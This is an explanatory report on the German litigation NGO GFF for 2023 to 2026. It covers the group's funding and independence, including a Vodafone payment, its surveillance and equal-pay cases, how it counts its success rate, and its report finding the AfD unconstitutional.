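For a long time GFF had very little in reserve, and it began 2023 with an accumulated loss of about €42,000. By the end of 2024 it had free reserves of €578,379 and had set aside another €496,788 for expected costs. It also had €2.9 million in the bank but almost €2 million in other liabilities, presumably in large part grant money for work it had yet to do. The €1.1 million it reported for the end of 2025 would cover about three and a half months of spending at that year's rate. That is comfortable by GFF's earlier standards, but not large for an organisation with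 38 employees and dozens of open cases.

### How independent is it?

GFF says that it doesn't accept government funding. The lobby register supports this for 2025, showing no public grant to GFF above €10,000. In 2019, however, GFF and the Federal Agency for Civic Education, a public body, held a conference for the Basic Law's 70th birthday, and GFF reported at the time that the agency had paid a substantial part of the costs. GFF now describes such events as joint projects in which each side covered its own share, without a grant. These accounts can both be true, but taxpayers helped pay for the event. Spitz also has a seat, disclosed in the register, on the Nationaler Normenkontrollrat, a council that advises the federal government on the costs of new laws. This gives the government no hold over GFF's budget.

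Companies are a harder case because GFF accepts money from them. Its published rules bar donations that require something in return or could influence its strategy. The executive board and the "Board of Directors" review every corporate donation of €10,000 or more and reject any that could affect the choice or conduct of cases. These rules are sensible, but the people who apply them also have to balance the budget, and no outsider has to approve their decisions.

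The Vodafone payment tested this approach. In 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) imposed two fines totalling €45 million on Vodafone's German subsidiary. According to BfDI (2025), dishonest employees at partner agencies had invented contracts or changed existing ones at customers' expense. Vodafone was fined €15 million for failing to check these agencies properly and €30 million for weak security in its online customer portal. It accepted and paid both fines, according to heise online's *BfDI record fines*.

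Vodafone also gave several million euros to organisations that promote data protection and digital skills or fight online bullying, according to *Federalny niemiecki organ nadzorczy nakłada kary administracyjne w łącznej wysokości 45 milionów* (2025) by UODO, the Polish data protection authority. GFF received a one-off payment of €300,000, which it connects to the same proceeding. This payment was not part of the fine, which goes to the state.

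GFF says Vodafone gave the money in recognition of the value of data protection and digital rights. It also says it always reserves the right to refuse company money and first checks carefully for any risk of influence or other reasons to decline. It doesn't say what it considered in Vodafone's case or whether anyone objected.

There is a reasonable case for accepting the payment. It was a single sum, so GFF has no future instalments to lose by annoying Vodafone, and it made up only about 7% of the year's income. A group that defends privacy is also a fitting recipient when a company that has mishandled its customers' data gives money away.

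The case against the gift is mostly about appearances. A company under investigation gains some respectability by giving to a civil rights group. In the same year, GFF and several partners complained to the Federal Network Agency about Deutsche Telekom, one of Vodafone's main competitors, accusing it of slowing down online services that don't pay extra. GFF would probably point out a similar coincidence at a ministry, but nothing suggests that the payment had anything to do with the complaint.

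GFF at least disclosed the payment prominently. The lobby register names only donors who give more than 10% of the total, and €300,000 was just under that threshold. Stiftung Mercator was the only donor above it. Mercator is also the larger test of GFF's independence, because losing its money would hurt GFF far more than offending Vodafone would. If the register and the annual report count that money in the same way, Mercator provided about a third of all institutional grants in 2025.

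### Suing in its own name

GFF published its conflict-of-interest rules in connection with its application to the Federal Office of Justice to join the list of organisations that may bring cross-border class actions. The rules would become more important if GFF brought such cases. These actions are based on a 2020 EU directive that lets approved organisations sue companies on behalf of large numbers of consumers, including in other member states. The organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice and, where national law provides for it, to order compensation.

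Such an organisation must have consumer protection as one of its purposes. GFF's March 2025 bylaws list consumer advice and consumer protection alongside promoting democracy and research.

Approval would let GFF sue as the plaintiff in class actions instead of supporting one, on behalf of people it had mostly never met. That would remove one difficulty of strategic litigation, which is that plaintiffs may settle or give up. It would also move GFF further from its early agreement to leave cases against companies to NOYB, though the Center for User Rights had already moved it in that direction.

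Class actions could involve much larger sums, and others could be more tempted to use GFF for their own gain. A company might want to pay for a class action against a competitor, and an investor might want a share of the compensation. GFF therefore rules out money from anyone with a financial interest in the outcome of a particular class action. If an institution offers money for a specific class action, the executive board must first check whether the donor has an economic interest in it, record its decision in the minutes and keep the minutes for at least ten years.

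Vodafone shows why this matters. A consumer class action might target a phone company with millions of customers, some of them victims of fraudulent contracts. If GFF sued Vodafone, or conspicuously didn't, people would ask about the €300,000.

### The cases GFF did not bring

In December 2026 GFF asked the public for €116,000 by the end of the year to start two projects in 2027. Of this, €66,000 is for two cases about homelessness. German social law entitles people in particular difficulty to help with keeping or obtaining a home, but in practice welfare offices offer little more than advice and help with applications. GFF wants a court to rule that the office must find a home for someone if everything else fails. One father who contacted GFF had been living for seven years with his partner and four children in a single room of less than 22 square metres.

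The other €50,000 is for a constitutional complaint against a planned package of surveillance laws. The package would let police use AI to compare the faces of suspects, witnesses and victims with photos from the internet. GFF is raising the money before the laws exist, which makes sense given the one-year limit for filing.

GFF probably could have found €116,000 without an appeal. The sum is about a tenth of the free reserve it reported for the end of 2025, and according to the small print, donations also support its other work. But the reserve has to cover the cases already in court, and each new case commits GFF for years. GFF admits in the appeal, *Beide Klagen 2027 ermöglichen!*, that it could not pursue several promising cases in 2026 because it lacked time and money. Lincoln adds that this happens repeatedly. Families in emergency housing had often asked for help, but until then GFF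 had not taken on their cases.

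## What followed the court victories, 2023 to 2026

GFF won its two best-known surveillance cases, then went back to court over the law meant to fix the problem in each. One of these disputes has reached the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. GFF has also been suing employers and online platforms, and in 2026 it published a report on whether the Federal Constitutional Court could ban the AfD.

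### Police data analysis

Automated data analysis is the official German term for police software that links and searches many databases at once. Police in four states use a version from the US company Palantir, according to *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*. Hesse calls its version Hessendata, and Bavaria calls its version VeRA. The software can bring up people who have done nothing wrong. GFF points out that reporting a crime or being in a traffic accident can be enough.

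GFF's first complaints, which Görlitz dates to 2018 and 2019, challenged provisions in the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg. The Federal Constitutional Court decided them together on 16 February 2023. It found both provisions unconstitutional but did not ban the data analysis software. The judges treated the analysis as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification, because combining data can reveal things about a person that no single database shows.

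How strict the conditions must be depends on how much data the police may include and which methods they may use. If the law allows almost any data and method, officers need specific facts that point to a danger to something as important as life or liberty. If it limits the data and the methods, the threshold can be lower. Hamburg's provision was void at once. Hesse, whose police were already using the software, could keep its provision, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

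This sliding scale left legislatures plenty of discretion. Hesse rewrote its law, but GFF thought the new version still fell short and filed another complaint in 2024. GFF and the Chaos Computer Club challenged Bavaria's law in July 2025. Bavaria says it uses its VeRA software against the most serious crime. GFF objects that the police may use it before there is any danger, and that people lack adequate protection from software errors or discrimination.

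| Police law | Complaint | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse (first version) and Hamburg | 2018 and 2019 | Won in February 2023 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2022 | Moot after the state changed its law in early 2026 |
| Hesse (revised version) | 2024 | Undecided |
| Bavaria | July 2025 | Undecided |

The 2023 judgment required Hesse to write a new law and set a standard that every other state has to meet. It didn't stop the police from using the software, and a state that wants to buy it can now use the judgment as a guide to writing a law that will survive a court challenge. The result in North Rhine-Westphalia is the hardest to assess, because the old law is gone, as GFF wanted, but there was no ruling on it, and anyone who objects to the new law has to bring a new case.

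### The BND Act after 2020

The Bundestag replaced the parts of the BND Act that had failed in court in 2020. GFF argues that legislators ignored the court's requirements and gave the BND new powers. According to GFF, the BND can now monitor much of what people in Germany do online without suspecting them of anything, store the data for months, and use spyware abroad with almost no restrictions. GFF also says that foreigners who live in Germany lose their protection as soon as they leave the country, even briefly, and that the law fails to protect journalists' communications with confidential sources, a central issue in the first case.

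GFF filed a second constitutional complaint, which the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear. The refusal doesn't mean the law is constitutional, but it leaves the law in force and GFF without a ruling to cite. In March 2025 GFF and Reporters Without Borders therefore applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, GFF's first case there. That court can find that Germany has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, but it can't void a German statute, so even if GFF won, changing the law would be up to the Bundestag.

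The Bundestag may change Germany's intelligence law before the European Court of Human Rights rules on it. GFF commented on a draft reform in 2026 and lists the comment under *Publikationen*. If the reform rewrites the disputed provisions, the court could be ruling on a law that no longer applies.

The principle established in 2020 still stands, and the dispute is now about how much protection foreigners abroad get. This is progress, though probably less than the complainants expected when they won.

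### Orders that the government did not follow

Hesse and the Bundestag passed new laws, but in other cases the government has not done what a court or a UN committee told it to do. Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026), whose German chapter GFF contributed, gives several examples from 2025. In June the Berlin administrative court ruled that turning people away at the border was unlawful. The governing coalition treated the decision as binding only in the cases before the court, although the court's reasoning applies to nearly all such cases. Judges also ordered the Foreign Office to issue visas to Afghans to whom Germany had promised admission, but the government still rejected many of them.

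The third example is one of GFF's own cases. Since October 2024, German law has denied benefits to certain asylum seekers for whom another European country is responsible. One of them had been homeless since February 2025, and GFF took his complaint to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. On 17 October the committee asked Germany to provide him with basic housing, health care and subsistence while it considered the case. According to Liberties, the committee regards such requests as binding, but Germany did not comply.

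GFF's annual report nevertheless includes the committee's request among the year's successes, as a "stage win".

### Three out of four

At GFF's tenth anniversary in September 2025, its spokesperson, Maria Scharlau, said it had conducted 104 cases, 45 of them constitutional complaints, and had "won three out of four cases", heise online reported. According to GFF's annual report, courts had decided about 70 of these cases, and GFF had succeeded in three quarters of those. That is roughly 52 successes, or half of all the cases it had started.

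Leaving undecided cases out of the success rate is fair, since GFF hasn't lost them and their outcomes could move the rate either way. The bigger problem is that GFF itself decides what counts as a success, and neither source gives its criteria.

Democracy Reporting International, an organisation that studies elections and online debate, wanted data from the platform X to look for interference in the German election of February 2025. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to such data. With GFF's support, the organisation applied to the Berlin regional court for an urgent order. On 13 May, eleven weeks after the election, the court rejected the application because the matter was not urgent.

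GFF calls the decision an "important partial success". The court accepted that researchers can enforce their right to data where they do their research. X runs its European business from Ireland, so this could spare a German institute from having to sue there. But one regional court's view doesn't bind other courts, and the decision didn't require X to hand over anything. Together with nine digital rights organisations, GFF also complained to regulators that advertisers on X could target or exclude people by sexual orientation or political views.

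GFF's "first success" against a ban on begging in Hamburg's public transport is weaker still. GFF's plaintiff gets his fine back because a local court gave a default judgment against the operator of the city's suburban trains. German courts give such judgments when the other side fails to appear or respond, so the ruling did not settle whether the ban is lawful, which was the reason for suing. GFF hopes a second suit, against another Hamburg operator, will answer that question.

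GFF doesn't say whether it counts these cases as wins, or how it counts the 2021 complaint about software vulnerabilities, which the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed in an order that GFF now uses to lobby for better rules. With only about 70 decisions, reclassifying seven wins as losses, or the reverse, would change the success rate by ten percentage points. Even 65% would be very good for an organisation that often challenges whole statutes. The number of decisions that changed a law or an official practice would be a better measure, but GFF doesn't publish it.

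### Employers and universities

GFF's second major equal pay case was a clearer win. A department head at Daimler earned 30% less than an equally qualified male colleague. On 23 October 2025 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a woman may compare her salary with that of any one male colleague who does comparable work, and doesn't have to accept the median of the male comparison group as the benchmark. An employer that can't justify the difference must pay all of it. In another GFF case in 2023, the same court had ruled that a man's tougher salary negotiation does not justify paying a woman less.

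The defendant in this case was a private company. The ruling will help women who have never heard of GFF, because well-paid men often earn far more than the male median.

On 17 November 2025 the higher regional court of Thuringia extended GFF's arguments about police surveillance to universities. During the pandemic some universities had begun to monitor online exams with software that recognised students' faces and analysed where they were looking. The court held that this biometric monitoring violated the students' privacy and their right to control their own data. GFF expects the ruling to matter for workplace surveillance too.

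### The AfD report

GFF's most controversial project was the report for which it had raised money in early 2025. Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' conduct show that it is out to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can decide this, and only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the states) or the federal government can ask it to. GFF could therefore only predict the court's ruling.

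The domestic intelligence service had classified the AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist party in May 2025. That classification involves a different legal test, and GFF thought the service had left out important evidence, including parliamentary documents and the party's state branches. GFF's own team of eight, half of them lawyers, worked for 13 months. According to GFF's *Nach einem Jahr Prüfung ist unser Gutachten fertig*, the team analysed 3,060,680 public items, well over the roughly two million planned. About 2.9 million were social media posts, and the rest were press releases and parliamentary documents. Language models helped sift this material for relevance before lawyers assessed it.

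GFF published the result, about 1,500 pages long, on 25 June 2026. It concluded that the AfD is unconstitutional and that an application to ban it would very probably succeed. Half of the argument concerns democracy, which GFF says the party threatens by seeking to prosecute its political opponents and by already intimidating them. In 2019, for example, AfD co-leader Alice Weidel promised to make sure Angela Merkel "ultimately ends up in court". According to DW's *German lawyers* (2026), Moini argued that such threats target legitimate decisions on matters like migration and the pandemic, not crimes. The other half concerns human dignity, which GFF believes the party would violate in its treatment of Germans with a migrant background, Muslims, asylum seekers, and trans and non-binary people.

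DW objects that the NPD, the neo-Nazi party with which Moini compared the AfD, survived two attempts to ban it. But in the second case, in 2017, the judges found the NPD's aims unconstitutional and declined to ban it because it was too weak to achieve them. That reason would not apply to the AfD, which reaches 29% in some polls.

GFF asked two professors of constitutional law to review the work and published their opinions. Möllers, in *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte*, found that it fully met scholarly standards and that its results were well defensible. He called it the strongest indication so far that the party is hostile to the constitution, but he was less sure than GFF about Muslims and sexual minorities, because he draws the line between discrimination and a violation of human dignity somewhat differently. (He had represented the Bundesrat in the failed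 case against the NPD, so he knows how these proceedings can go wrong.)

The second opinion is more critical. Schönberger (2026), in *Rechtswissenschaftliches Gutachten zur Bewertung des Gutachtens „Ist die Alternative für Deutschland verfassungswidrig?“*, agreed that the team had kept an open mind and had shown that the AfD as a whole seeks to suppress its opponents. But she rejected GFF's standard for human dignity and nearly all the findings that depend on it. She made an exception for two demands by state branches, one for separate classes for refugee children, but added that these did not involve the whole party.

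GFF's website summary says that both reviewers confirmed the paper's scholarly standards and openness, but omits that one of them was unconvinced by half the argument. This omission is serious, though it may not affect the conclusion. Moini says that opposing any one of the three core elements of the basic order (dignity, democracy and the rule of law) is enough, and both reviewers accepted the finding on democracy. But Schönberger warns that any forecast here is shaky, because the court has ruled on the substance of a ban or funding cut for only three parties.

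Three criminal law scholars, Elisa Hoven, Marco Vöhringer and Frauke Rostalski, criticised the report more harshly in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. *Zurück zur Sache* (2026), a reply on Verfassungsblog, conceded that some criticism was justified but rejected most of theirs. Two days later, the three scholars responded on Verfassungsblog with *Zurück zur Sache?* (2026), saying the reply had misrepresented them.

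The political reactions changed very little. Five members of the Bundestag, from the CDU to the Left, called for the court to examine the party. But they had already backed a motion for a ban in the previous parliament, according to SSW's *Juristisches Gutachten hält Gesamtpartei der AfD für verfassungswidrig*. *Nach neuem Gutachten* (am Orde, 2026) reported that one of them, the Social Democrat Carmen Wegge, wanted the federal government and the states to prepare an application together. Weidel dismissed the report as AI-generated after learning that the team had used the model Claude Opus. According to the report, a human checked the model's analyses. Most of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, remained opposed, and the bodies that could apply for a ban have hesitated, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Warum ein AFD-Verbotsverfahren trotz neuem Gutachten umstritten ist*.

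### Is GFF still non-partisan?

The GFF, which calls itself strictly non-partisan, has concluded in a report that one of Germany's largest parties is unconstitutional. The GFF's Secretary General is a Green, and the leaders of the Green parliamentary group wrote to the other parties about the report on the day it came out.

GFF can reasonably answer that being non-partisan means not working for a party, and that the Basic Law provides for party bans. It has also sued governments across most of the political spectrum. The Hesse and Hamburg police laws that it successfully challenged in 2023 both came from coalitions that included the Greens. GFF would also be very unlikely to have published Schönberger's opinion if its only aim had been to act against the AfD.

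GFF's fundraising is harder to defend on this point. Before the state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania in September 2026, it asked in *#Bereit* for donations to prepare cases against named AfD plans. The plans are public and many look plainly unlawful, so a legal organisation has good reason to prepare for them. But an appeal that names one party weeks before an election will look like campaigning to that party's voters. GFF has not become an arm of the Greens, but it has probably lost any chance of persuading AfD supporters that it would defend their rights too.

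### What courts can't do

Two speakers at the anniversary warned GFF against expecting too much from litigation. Gabriele Britz, a judge at the Federal Constitutional Court until 2023, said courts could "at best slow down certain developments and create hurdles". Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union said his organisation had filed more than 80 lawsuits against Donald Trump's policies and won about three quarters, much the same rate as GFF's. But he thought the law could not replace politics, heise online reported.

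Some of GFF's best results took years to win. In 2019, Berlin police without a warrant used a battering ram to break into a Guinean man's room in a refugee hostel to deport him. In early 2023, police searched the home of Fabian Kienert, a journalist at the station Radio Dreyeckland, because he had linked to the archive of a banned website. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for both men in November 2025, about six years after the hostel raid and almost three years after the search of Kienert's home. Police now have to respect those rulings.

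GFF has also tried to influence laws before they are passed, by commenting on drafts and sending experts to parliamentary hearings. Its own selection of its publications includes five to seven such statements or position papers for each year from 2023 to 2026. One, from 2024, dealt with a CDU/CSU proposal to introduce VeRA at federal level. GFF also met the new federal minister for digital affairs in July 2025 through its alliance Bündnis F5. Legislators can ignore this work, but it costs far less than a lawsuit, and GFF can use the objections they ignore in a later court brief.

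The preparations for the 2026 state elections follow the same logic. GFF wanted complaints ready in case an AfD government restricted demonstrations, kept refugee children out of regular schools or used police data analysis against migrants, journalists and political opponents. It can't sue over an election promise alone. Jannik Jaschinski, who coordinates cases on democracy, explains in GFF's appeal that such measures would apply until somebody challenged them. Preparing early could save months before a complaint is filed, but it would do little to shorten the wait for a judgment, which lasted about four years in the first data analysis cases.
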